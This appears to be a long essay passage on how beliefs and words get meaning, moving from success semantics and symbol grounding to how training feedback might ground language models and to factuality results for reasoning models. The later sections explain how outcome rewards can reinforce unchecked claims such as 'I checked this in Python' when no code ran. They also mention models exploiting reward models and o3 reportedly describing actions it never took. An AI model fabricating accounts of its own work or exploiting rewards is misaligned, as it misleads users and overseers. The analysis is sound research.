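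She also believes that the library is haunted, but has never acted on any belief about haunting. Her past actions settle which building this belief is about, but not what she believes about it. If only the actions she has performed can fix content, they fix the content of an untested belief only if all its parts also occur in tested ones.

The parts must also combine by some rule, and "5 o'clock on the sun" lacks one. Her past actions also fit a reading on which "sells bread" means one thing for shops and something else for libraries. As with plus, something besides the record of successes has to favor the straightforward reading, such as Lewis's point that some meanings are more natural than others.

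Blackburn based his version of the theory on the parts of beliefs. On his account, a term refers to a thing if, when actions based on beliefs containing the term succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. González de Prado Salas (2018) reports in *Still Unsuccessful* that one of Blackburn's reasons for starting from the parts was that it makes sentences people seldom or never use easier to deal with.

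### Obstacles nobody thought of

In 1994 Robert Brandom pointed out that ignorance can spoil an action as easily as error can. Someone who wants cookies may be right that they are in the kitchen cupboard and still not get them, because the cupboard is locked and she had no belief about the lock. Whyte replied that she must also have believed that nothing would get in her way. Nanay objects that people often try things without being sure they will work, so they don't need this belief to act. If we credit them with it anyway because it would guarantee success, the principle is true by definition.

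Dokic and Engel suggest that the missing beliefs are implicit. Somebody who picks up a glass is in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table, even if she never thought about it. But as González de Prado Salas replies, this only works when she succeeds. To explain a failure, the theory needs her to have falsely believed that the glass wasn't stuck, and a glass that won't move hardly entitles her to believe that.

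He is less worried than Nanay that the principle becomes empty, because one can still learn about a belief by comparing different actions. But he objects that these comparisons may never rule out every obstacle as part of what the belief is about. Suppose somebody believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If she wants to cook fresh pasta, she will fail if the pasta is rotten. If she wants to set her thermometer to 100°C, rotten pasta doesn't matter, but a lot of salt in the water does. The salt wouldn't spoil the pasta, so comparing the two actions shows that the belief isn't about either rotten pasta or salt. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions. She could do other things with boiling water at low pressure, but these may share further obstacles with the first two.

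This limits how far success can fix the content of an untested belief, because the belief inherits any condition that the comparisons failed to remove from its concepts. If everything a person has done with boiling water depended on ordinary air pressure, her successes don't settle whether her concept is of boiling or of boiling at ordinary pressure. The difference doesn't matter in her kitchen, but it could determine whether her belief that water once boiled on Mars is true.

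### Beliefs far from any action

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2003 that success semantics gives the best account of what animals and infants believe but has no prospects for people who use language. His reason, which Shojaeenejad quotes, is that "so many of our beliefs have little direct contact with actions or desires." He also argued that some thoughts require a public language, including thoughts about other people's mistaken beliefs and about the past in general.

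Nanay restricts the theory further, to the mental states that immediately guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. He borrows a distinction from Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) between *immodest* theories, which are meant to explain all representation in naturalistic terms, and *modest* ones, which are meant to do so only for the most basic kind. Nanay's version is modest, so it leaves complex thoughts to other theories, which may presuppose the basic kind.

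These are not beliefs, as he shows with a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and try to throw a ball into a basket. At first they miss, but after some practice they hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they have relearned the throw. During this relearning they see the basket straight ahead and believe that it is there, yet something that guides the arm is wrong at first and then improves. Nanay identifies the content of such a state with the condition *C* that makes the action more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the person's mind:

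$$P(\text{success} \mid C) > P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } C)$$

Because *C* only has to improve the odds, an unforeseen obstacle no longer refutes the account. But the contents it yields are limited. If Judy wants to slap Cary Grant, the state that guides her hand represents where the face is and how far away, but not whose face it is. Nanay accepts this, and says that his proposal doesn't help to explain the content of other mental states. If success fixes no more content than he thinks, it gives none to claims in words, whether or not anyone has tested them.

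Shojaeenejad defends the immodest theory. He says that nobody acts on general relativity alone, but people who want a GPS receiver to show the right position act on it together with beliefs about satellite engineering. On his account, the content of a belief about relativity is the constant contribution it makes to the success of every such combination of beliefs. He adds that even if a thought requires language, something must still explain its content, and that may be success.

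He also tries to show how the whole system could get started. It begins with desires for one's own experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Fake chocolate that tastes right fulfils this desire, so the problem with imitation cherries doesn't arise. These desires give content to a first level of beliefs, the ones that combine with them to cause behaviour. Those beliefs then give content to a second level of desires. A state is a desire for some outcome if it combines with those beliefs to cause behaviour that would make the outcome more likely if the beliefs were true. The second level of desires gives content to a second level of beliefs, and so on up to thoughts of any complexity.

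The GPS example counters Bermúdez's reason, because a belief with little direct contact with action can still have plenty of indirect contact. But the example is convenient, since engineers rely on relativity, while nobody builds anything that depends on what happens inside a black hole. On Shojaeenejad's theory, a physicist's beliefs about the inside of a black hole may get their content from possible actions, or from parts such as mass and gravity that also occur in beliefs engineers use.

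A more general difficulty comes from González de Prado Salas. He doesn't discuss the thesis, but he does attack Nanay's idea of raising the probability of success, which Shojaeenejad extends to beliefs. His example is a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. To put some invented numbers on it, suppose the fly is equally likely to be in any of 100 spots. The frog aims at one of them and catches the fly nine times out of ten if it is there. Since the tongue sometimes veers to the right, the frog also catches the fly two times out of ten if it is in the next spot along. Anywhere else, the fly always escapes. Then

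$$P(\text{catch} \mid \text{next spot}) = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{catch} \mid \text{not next spot}) = \frac{0.9}{99} \approx 0.009.$$

A fly in the next spot makes success about 22 times as likely, so "The fly is in the next spot" passes Nanay's test, although the frog is aiming at a different spot. "The fly is in the right half of the frog's view" also passes, if both spots are in that half. Choosing the condition that makes success *most* likely would pick out, among the single spots, the one the frog is aiming at. But "The fly is in that spot and no gust of wind blows" makes success even more likely, so the problem of unforeseen obstacles returns.

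Rumfitt thinks that theories like Mellor's cover what a belief causes but leave out what it responds to. Someone who can plainly see that it isn't raining may act as if it were, but then she is pretending and doesn't believe it. This suggests that beliefs far from action could get their content from evidence, since people have evidence about the insides of black holes even if they have no use for it. However, Rumfitt's own theory takes truth for granted, whereas success semantics was supposed to explain what gives a belief its truth conditions.

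### Which possible actions count?

Most of the extension depends on counting actions that nobody performs. Whyte's principle refers to what a belief *would* cause, Dokic and Engel say that the relevant actions include more than our actual ones, and Blackburn counts "actual and possible" actions. The illustration shows why possible actions need to count. If only actual actions counted, nothing would have settled whether Y was about bread or money until the woman repaid her friend, but it is hard to believe that repaying £5 changed what she believed about the shop.

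González de Prado Salas doubts that possible actions can fix a belief's content, because people are disposed to act on any given belief in only a limited number of ways. Somebody in the 11th century could have had beliefs about chairs without being able to conceive of using one where there is no gravity. So her dispositions might not distinguish the belief that something is a chair from the belief that it is a chair in a place where things fall. A theorist could add actions that go beyond her dispositions, but would then have to decide what she would do. Different decisions would give her belief different contents, and nothing about her determines which is right.

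This objection applies to only some possible actions. Before the woman in the illustration repaid her friend, she was already disposed to do so on the strength of Z and only needed to want to. Such dispositions are facts about her as she is, so there is no reason to leave them out. The 11th-century woman would first have to acquire new concepts, and what she then did would depend on which ones she acquired. Such actions can't settle what she believes now, for the same reason that sums done with a brain the size of the universe can't settle what somebody means by "plus".

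Even if we count only the possible actions a person is already disposed to perform, many beliefs she has never acted on still get content. If the woman got hungry in the library, she would look for the bread counter, and if she wanted to see a ghost, she might go there at midnight. So even her belief about haunting gets some content from what she would do.

It is much harder to find an action for the belief that Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock. Someone with this belief could bet on it, but no bookmaker would pay without evidence, so her bet succeeds only if there is evidence of a sneeze. For her success to depend on the sneeze itself, she needs a desire that the sneeze would help to fulfil, such as wanting to write a biography of Socrates in which every sentence is true. But this desire is already about what Socrates did. On Shojaeenejad's construction,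 it would have to get that content from beliefs at a lower level, and those can't include the belief about the sneeze.

So if success in action gives this belief its truth condition, it does so through the belief's parts and the rule that combines them. Sneezing and sleep are easy to account for, since people act on beliefs about both every day. "Socrates" is harder, because everyone who uses the name today learned it from other people's words.

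## 1990 to 2024: how grounded symbols pass meaning to others

People learn many words, such as "Socrates", only from other people's words. Someone who has never encountered a zebra can learn what one is from a single sentence. Since 1990, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how much a learner must learn from direct contact with things before it can learn the rest from words. Like a language model trained on checked answers, the learners in their experiments receive corrections for only some of their words.

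### Horses with stripes

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked what could ground the symbols in a computer program. A payroll program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and it would run the same way if its users took the symbols to stand for something else. Explaining the symbols with more symbols doesn't help, as his example of the all-Chinese dictionary shows.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols directly to what the senses deliver. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of sensory representation he had in mind. An *iconic* representation is an analogue of the pattern that an object casts on the senses, and people can tell two objects apart by comparing their iconic representations. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things, so someone can use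 it to recognise a horse she hasn't seen before. "Horse" becomes an elementary symbol when it names such a category. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbol system to combine their names.

Suppose someone has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (2023) quotes Harnad's conclusion that "'zebra' inherits the grounding" of the two familiar words. In principle, she could identify a zebra the first time she saw one. Nobody has corrected her use of "zebra", but it could be tested on real zebras.

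The zebra example combines familiar parts using a rule, that a zebra is anything that is both a horse and striped. But the learner has to know which rule applies to each phrase, because a toy horse isn't a horse and a sea horse isn't a horse that lives in the sea.

Combining words also lets us name things that nobody could ever find. Harnad discusses a "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anybody looks at it or points an instrument at it. "There is a peekaboo unicorn in the garden" seems to mean something because "horse", "horn" and "vanish" do, although no observation could confirm it. Dummett's anti-realist would accept that people understand the sentence, but would deny that combining its parts gives it truth conditions beyond all possible evidence.

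Coelho Mollo and Millière object to an earlier step. Iconic and categorical representations are themselves representations, so something must still make them about horses. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect the word "horse" to many sights, sounds and movements, but only through recordings. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that a word is grounded by the capacity to recognise and manipulate the things it refers to. A predictor of recordings can't pick out a horse in a field, so by this standard the network is not a counterexample.

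### Learning by toil and by theft

Around 2000, Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and colleagues built small neural networks to test whether grounding extends to words for things a learner has only heard described. In one experiment, by Cangelosi, Alberto Greco and Harnad, the networks received images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles on a simulated retina of 7 by 7 units. They learned to sort the images and then to name the four shapes, with correction after each attempt, a process the researchers called "sensorimotor toil".

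Next, the networks had to learn the names "symmetric", for the circles and squares, and "asymmetric", for the ellipses and rectangles. Some learned these by toil too. In "symbolic theft", the others received no images at this stage, only combinations of the old names with the new ones, as if somebody had told them that a square is symmetric.

One way to test whether a stolen name is grounded is to show the network an image and see whether it produces the name. The researchers also compared the networks' internal states. When a network learns a category by toil, its states for two members become more alike, and its states for members and non-members become less alike. Psychologists find a similar effect in people and call it categorical perception. Finding this effect for a stolen category is evidence that the name has become connected to the images.

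Grounding did transfer in this sense, but only with suitable architectures and inputs. If the name "square" puts the network into much the same internal state as an image of a square, the network will also do after the image whatever it learns to do after the name. If the two states are unrelated, it learns only that one name goes with another, and an image of a square won't lead it to "symmetric".

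In another simulation, Cangelosi and Harnad made foragers' survival depend on how they categorized mushrooms. The foragers had to eat mushrooms with one feature, mark the location of those with another, and return to those with both, while ignoring three irrelevant features. They all learned to eat and mark by trial and error. Some then learned where to return in the same way, while others learned it from calls that combined the signals for eating and marking. When the two groups competed, the group that learned from calls always won. Its members' internal states also showed categorical perception for the "return" category, which they had learned only from calls.

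These results are about accuracy and internal similarity, but they support a conclusion about content better than such results usually do, because the networks had read no human text. A correct "symmetric" in response to an image could therefore come only through the names they had learned by toil. The evidence covers only categories whose members the researchers could show to the networks, which excludes anything like last century's rain.

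### How few words need direct grounding

In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues used dictionaries to estimate how many words a person must learn directly before definitions can supply the rest. They drew an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They then removed every word that defines no other word, and repeated this until no such words were left. They called the remaining words, about a tenth of the dictionary, its kernel.

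A *minimal grounding set* is a smallest set of words from which one can reach all the others through definitions. It is smaller than the kernel, as a dictionary of five words shows (ignoring small words such as "not"):

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| animal | anything like a horse |
| horse | big animal |
| pony | small horse |

"Pony" isn't used to define any of the other words, so it is removed first. The other four are each used in a definition, so they form the kernel. They include two circles of definitions: "big" and "small" define each other, and so do "animal" and "horse". A learner who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of its words from definitions alone. She therefore needs at least one word from each circle, and any of the four possible pairs is enough. For example, if she has learned "small" and "animal" directly, she can work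 out "big" from "small", then "horse" from "big" and "animal", and finally "pony" from "small" and "horse".

In a dictionary of any size, too, a set of words is sufficient if and only if every circle of definitions contains at least one of them. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the smallest such sets contain about 1% of a dictionary's words, and that each dictionary has a huge number of these sets. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad puts their size at around 1,000 words. He adds that people probably ground more words directly than the minimum, and that two people needn't ground the same ones.

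This makes it less worrying that training checks only a small part of what a language model writes, but it also matters which part is checked. Someone who has learned "big" and "small" directly still can't use them to define "horse". Similarly, a learner with direct grounding only for number words could define "even" and "prime" but not "rain".

The calculation also assumes that definitions pass on meaning, but most definitions are only approximate. By the table's definition, a foal is a pony, so someone relying on it would think "There is a pony in the field" was true if the field contained only a foal. Harnad thinks approximation is not the problem, because people can always add more words to a definition, whereas a circle of ungrounded words stays ungrounded however many they add. His argument supports the idea that the learner's word has some connection to ponies, but the definition must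 also be accurate enough for her word to have the same truth conditions as other people's.

### Names and particular events

Definitions work best for general words. "Zebra" applies to anything that fits its definition, but "Socrates" applies to one man, however many others resemble him. If a teacher explains "Socrates" as "the philosopher who drank hemlock in Athens", the explanation contains another name, and explaining "Athens" as "a city in Greece" adds a third. Replacing every name with general words gives something like "a philosopher who drank poison in a city near the sea", which could fit several people or nobody.

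A description can also be false of the person it is meant to identify. Suppose historians found that Socrates died of a fever and that somebody else drank the hemlock. People who had used the name would have been wrong about how Socrates died, but they would still have been talking about him. Kripke drew this kind of conclusion in lectures in 1970. On his account, the name refers to Socrates because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him, and each speaker in the chain intended to use the name as the previous one did.

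The same difficulty arises for particular past events. Definitions can explain "sneezed", "sleep" and "night", but not which night somebody is talking about. "The night before Socrates took the hemlock" identifies the night through a name, and a calendar date identifies it by counting from another event.

A language model trained on text receives the name from people who belong to Kripke's chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in their blog post that people also learn about ancient cities through books and testimony, though a model depends on such sources for everything. The model can be a link in the chain if that requires only that its use of the name derives from earlier uses. If a link must intend to refer to the same person, whether the model qualifies depends on whether language models have intentions.

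"I timed this code on my laptop" contains no names, but like names, "I", "this" and "my" depend on more than their definitions. By definition, "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but only the conversation determines who that is. So if the model's general words have content, the conversation could supply the rest of what the sentence needs to be a false claim about the model.

### Colours and directions from a few examples

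In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could connect a whole family of words to something outside ordinary prose after seeing only a few examples. They drew small grids in text, each with a special character in one cell. They showed the model some grids labelled with the character's position, such as "left", then tested it on new grids and on related words missing from the examples, such as "right". They did the same with colours, written as codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light, in which pure red is (255, 0, 0).

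According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the smaller models couldn't generalise to words missing from the examples. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, could do so for both positions and colours, and many of its errors made intuitive sense. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the grid world. Suppose the examples show that "north" is to the right and "east" is down. A model that uses the relations among the four words will put "south" on the left, opposite "north", while one that repeats the usual convention will put it at the bottom.

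Other researchers have found similar structure inside models. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that models' representations of colour words partly match a colour space based on human colour perception. The same year, Liétard and colleagues used models' internal states to predict the coordinates of cities and countries more accurately than chance, and larger models gave better predictions. Neither group repeated Patel and Pavlick's experiment, but both results support their explanation that a model can learn from text how the words in a family are related, and then needs only a few examples to place the rest.

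Harnad's learner gets from "horse" to "zebra" by a definition, while GPT-3 got from "north" to "south" by the relation between them. But the codes and grids were also strings of characters, so the examples connected words only to other symbols, not to colours or places. The same relations among words fit both the usual compass and the rotated one, so something else must determine which way north is.

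### How an internal state could get a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for this further element in a model's training history. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Certain neurons in the visual cortex can misrepresent edges, because natural selection favoured them for responding to edges. When they fire without an edge, they fail at their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that training can similarly give functions to a language model's internal states.

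Their main argument concerns the training after pretraining, when developers adjust a chatbot to produce the answers people prefer, with factual accuracy as one criterion. An internal state that helps the model answer accurately tends to survive this training because it carries information about the world, so carrying that information becomes its function. A false answer then counts as a failure by a standard that depends on how the world is. They add that helpfulness also depends on the world, because whether advice helps depends on what happens when somebody follows it.

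Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure compared with pretraining, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he confuses having content with being impressive. Many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system could do impressive things without any. This answers the objection as he put it, but not a related one. Pretraining builds most of a model's internal states, and fine-tuning leaves many of them largely unchanged, so defenders of the theory have to explain whether feedback selects a state that it merely leaves in place.

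Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can supply functions. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces, or holds an opponent's. When researchers altered these states to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has explicit rules and involves only a few kinds of things, such as pieces, squares and legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining on ordinary text to have this effect only in limited domains.

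Harnad rejects both arguments. In *Vector Grounding?* he says that a language model's words are grounded only for its users, and that an autonomous robot able to recognise and handle things would have a better chance of grounding its own words. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In the robot SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into simple actions, but the success or failure of those actions never changes the model, so the body adds nothing to its grounding. A later robot system, RT-2, does train on actions, and they think this may add to its grounding. The two sides could agree about a robot that learned from its own successes, but they disagree about models that have only text and feedback.

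### From rewarded answers to the rest

If functions come from feedback, they may still extend to answers that received none, because on this theory a function belongs to an internal state, and one state can contribute to many sentences. Suppose a state survived training because it carried the running total in sums that people or programs checked. The model later adds up a shopping bill that nobody checks, and the same state carries the running total again. It still has its function, just as a heart still has the function of pumping blood on a mountain where none of its owner's ancestors lived. If the state carries the wrong number, it misrepresents the total. Content would therefore extend from checked answers to unchecked ones wherever both depend on the same states.

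Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious. In a footnote, they say that feedback supplies functions at least in domains where it emphasised factual accuracy. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as a domain. If raters checked answers about geography but never about local history, a state that represents Paris could have got its function from the geography answers and then contribute to a claim about a Paris parish in 1720. But a state used only for parish records could not have got a function from this feedback. Unless pretraining had given it one, only part of the claim would have content, much as the woman's past actions settled which building she believed was haunted but not what she believed about it.

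Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to illustrate how much grounding depends on a model's history. One model goes through pretraining and feedback. Another goes through pretraining only but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same parameters, so it gives the same answers to every question. They argue that the states that owe their grounding to feedback in the first model are ungrounded in the second. If they are right, we can examine a finished model to find which internal states its checked and unchecked answers share, but to tell whether those states have content, we also need to know how the model was trained.

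It is also unclear what feedback selects for. Raters reward answers they judge accurate, so a state that tracked what raters would accept could survive just as well as one that tracked the facts. The two functions differ only where raters make mistakes or can't check. The same ambiguity exists between "It rained" and "There is evidence that it rained". There is less ambiguity when a program checks sums against stored answers, because those answers are nearly always right.

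### Success at which tasks?

Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose a stricter test and conclude that models trained only on text fail part of it. They treat grounding as a matter of degree and measure it separately for different tasks. One of their requirements resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about selection. The system must contain a mechanism *M* that it acquired because *M* improved its success at the tasks in question, and *M* must still contribute to that success. They measure the contribution by switching *M* on and off:

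$$\text{effect of } M = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{success} \mid M \text{ on}) - P(\text{success} \mid M \text{ off})\right]$$

If a model succeeds 90% of the time with the mechanism and 60% without it, the effect is 0.3. The evaluator decides in advance how large the effect must be. But a large effect is not enough, because a programmer could have built the mechanism in by hand.

Quigley and Maynard think that language models can pass this test for linguistic tasks, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, because their training selects for success with language. They think text-only models lack the right history for tasks that concern the world. Human feedback doesn't change their view, because they consider its links to truth conditions indirect unless the training includes interaction with the world or feedback grounded in it.

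Quigley and Maynard may disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière less than it seems. Suppose a rater looks up the height of a mountain and marks a model down for getting it wrong. The reward then depends partly on the mountain, through the people who measured it. Quigley and Maynard count "grounded labels" among the signals that can anchor a system to the world, and a rating based on a measurement seems much like a grounded label. If they accept that it is one, they can also accept that some fact-checked feedback selects for success at describing the world. If they insist on physical interaction, they need to explain why a person's reliance on other people's measurements doesn't raise the same problem.

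Even then, success at one group of tasks wouldn't count as selection for another. Their framework separately measures the share of new combinations of familiar words that the system interprets correctly, within a set tolerance. A robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" should be able to find "the red mug behind the bowl" in a new kitchen. If it interprets 17 of 20 such phrases correctly, it scores 0.85. This makes Harnad's zebra example testable, but computing the score requires a known right answer for every phrase.

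Claims that nobody can check have no such score, so how we judge them depends on which checkable tasks we group them with. An unchecked sum is easy to group with checked sums. But "I timed this code on my laptop" could be grouped with statements about code, some of which are checked in training, or with reports of the model's own actions, which may never have been checked.

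## September 2024 to April 2025: hopes of transfer and reports of fabrication

Rewarding a model for a correct sum changes numbers that it uses to write every sentence, so checking "The answer is 77" can also affect an unchecked claim such as "I timed this code on my laptop." In late 2024, this gave developers some reason to hope that training on mathematics and code would make models more accurate about other things too. By April 2025, testers were finding that one of the best reasoning models described actions it had never taken.

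### How a checked answer changes a model

For R1, DeepSeek used an algorithm from an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, which differ because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A program scores each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's *advantage* with the formula given earlier, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

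Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about the primes below 20: 77, 75, 78 and 58. The last three are wrong because the model added incorrectly, counted 1 as a prime, and left out 19, respectively. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, as in the earlier case of four right answers out of 16. The four advantages add up to zero. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the average would be zero and the group would not push the model in any direction. So the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

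When the algorithm adjusts the parameters, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Leaving out two safeguards, the parameters θ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}),$$

where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i* and π(*o*ᵢ,ₜ) is the probability the model gives to token *t*, in view of the question and the tokens before it. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. One safeguard limits how much a single update can profit from changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

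This formula does not confine the change to sums. The model uses the same parameters to add primes and to say when a church was built, so an update that makes "77" more probable may also change the date it gives for the church. Only testing can show whether the date changes and whether the new one is more accurate.

Under this outcome reward, an answer with two slips that cancel out still gets a 1, and training makes the tokens of both slips more probable along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes *process supervision*, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, but this replaces a check with a judgement. DeepSeek used no trained reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, because it had observed that the model being trained learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

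The score also ignores anything the model says beside the final number. Suppose the right answer includes the sentence "I checked this in Python", although the model had no way to run Python. The program reads the 77 and skips the sentence, but the tokens of the sentence still get +1.73. This doesn't mean that training always encourages such sentences, since they may also turn up in wrong answers. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if answer *i* contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. If we treat writing the sentence as a single choice, the average push towards it is

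$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i c_i = \frac{\text{cov}(r, c)}{s},$$

where cov(*r*, *c*) measures how far right answers and the sentence go together. If the right answer and one of the wrong ones contain it, the push is (1.73 − 0.58) / 4 ≈ +0.29. If all four contain it, the push is zero, and if only one wrong answer does, it is about −0.14.

So over many questions, training makes a sentence that no program checks more common if it tends to accompany right answers, for whatever reason. For example, the model may work more carefully in answers where it also writes that it has checked the result. Training then reinforces that claim equally whether or not the model ran any Python.

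### Early hopes for factual answers

The first results encouraged people who hoped for transfer. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on English mathematics questions also improved the model's scores on Chinese ones, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on one set of school problems. But the Chinese questions were still mathematics questions with definite answers. The evidence on facts about people and events came from OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and from R1.

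*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, such as who won an award in 2010 or when an album went gold. Two people had to independently give the same answer to each question. The table shows results for two reasoning models and two ordinary models of corresponding size, as percentages of all questions.

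| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 |

o1-preview gave many fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, but only about a third of the reduction came from knowing more answers. The rest came from abstaining. In the smaller pair, the reasoning model knew slightly *less* than the ordinary one, and its whole improvement came from abstaining. This is odd if we think of the reward for correct answers as the cause, because under that reward abstaining never pays better than guessing. Some other part of the training probably taught the models to hold back, or else the long reasoning made it easier for them to notice that they had no good answer.

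The calibration results slightly favour the second explanation. Wei and colleagues asked the models each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right, and the match was closer than for the other three models. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, however, all four models overstated it.

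The comparison may also make o1-preview look somewhat better than it is. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong, and for most of the collection all four were versions of GPT-4. Questions chosen this way are harder for GPT-4 and closely related models than for a model that makes different mistakes. o1-preview also came first in an outside test, *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), with 63.8% correct and 24.0% incorrect, but two ordinary Chinese models came very close.

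DeepSeek's results are more informative, because the company published scores for the intermediate versions of R1. On SimpleQA, R1 answered 30.1% of questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for V3, an ordinary chatbot that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model. The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, presented this as a sign that R1 could handle factual questions, and noted that o1 had likewise beaten GPT-4o. But R1 did worse than V3 on the Chinese questions. The January paper attributed this mainly to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some questions, and put its score without that training at over 70%.

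The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* for each stage show how unevenly factual accuracy moved (percentage of questions answered correctly):

| Version | Training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | ordinary chatbot | 24.9 | 68.0 |
| R1-Zero | checked rewards only | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | imitation of a few thousand worked examples | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus rewards on reasoning tasks | 28.2 | 64.2 |
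| Dev3 | imitation of reasoning and general answers | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus checked rewards and reward models | 30.1 | 63.7 |

From Dev1 to Dev2, rewards for reasoning raised the share of trivia questions answered correctly by more than ten percentage points in English and by five in Chinese. This gain is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the rewards may only have restored access to facts the model had already learned. Dev1 had done much worse than R1-Zero, which came from the same pretrained model, so imitating a few thousand examples had apparently made many facts harder to retrieve. In the last stage, the same training raised the English score and lowered the Chinese one.

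Rewards on mathematics may still help modestly with factual questions. A model that reasons at length can bring up several half-remembered dates and compare them before it answers, and these rewards may teach it to do so. But practice at algebra can't supply an album's release date that the model never learned from its training text. DeepSeek was most optimistic about tasks that a program can check. For tasks without a reliable check, it relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

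### More claims, right and wrong

OpenAI released two further reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. In their system card, which describes the developer's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) reports each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, with publicly known answers. It doesn't state what the hallucination rate is a share of. On SimpleQA, the two numbers add up to 100% for o3, so both are probably shares of all the questions asked. The last two columns below rest on that assumption.

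| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | No definite answer | Wrong, of answers attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

o3 gave more right answers than o1 and twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI explains that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and adds that more research is needed to understand the cause. For o4-mini it has an explanation, which is that smaller models know less about the world and so hallucinate more. Yet o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, had a rate of only 14.8%, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates*. Since o1 and o3-mini were both reasoning models, neither reasoning nor small size can be the whole story.

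Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so roughly 41% of its additional attempts succeeded. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty *p* for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. o3 then scores 59 − 33*p* and o1 scores 47 − 16*p*, so o3 is better only if *p* is below 12/17, or about 0.7. o3 is therefore better when wrong answers carry no penalty, as under the 1-or-0 rule in training, but it would be worse for a journalist writing about the people in question, because errors would do more harm there.

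On SimpleQA, the difference was much smaller. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. It is hard to say why the gap was so much larger on PersonQA, because OpenAI had shared no further details of that test, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out. Nobody outside the company could check whether the wrong answers were near misses or inventions.

### Code on an imaginary laptop

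Both tests consist of questions that somebody else knows the answer to. They don't measure what a model says about its own work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated such statements by o3 before the model's release, and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in the same week as OpenAI's system card.

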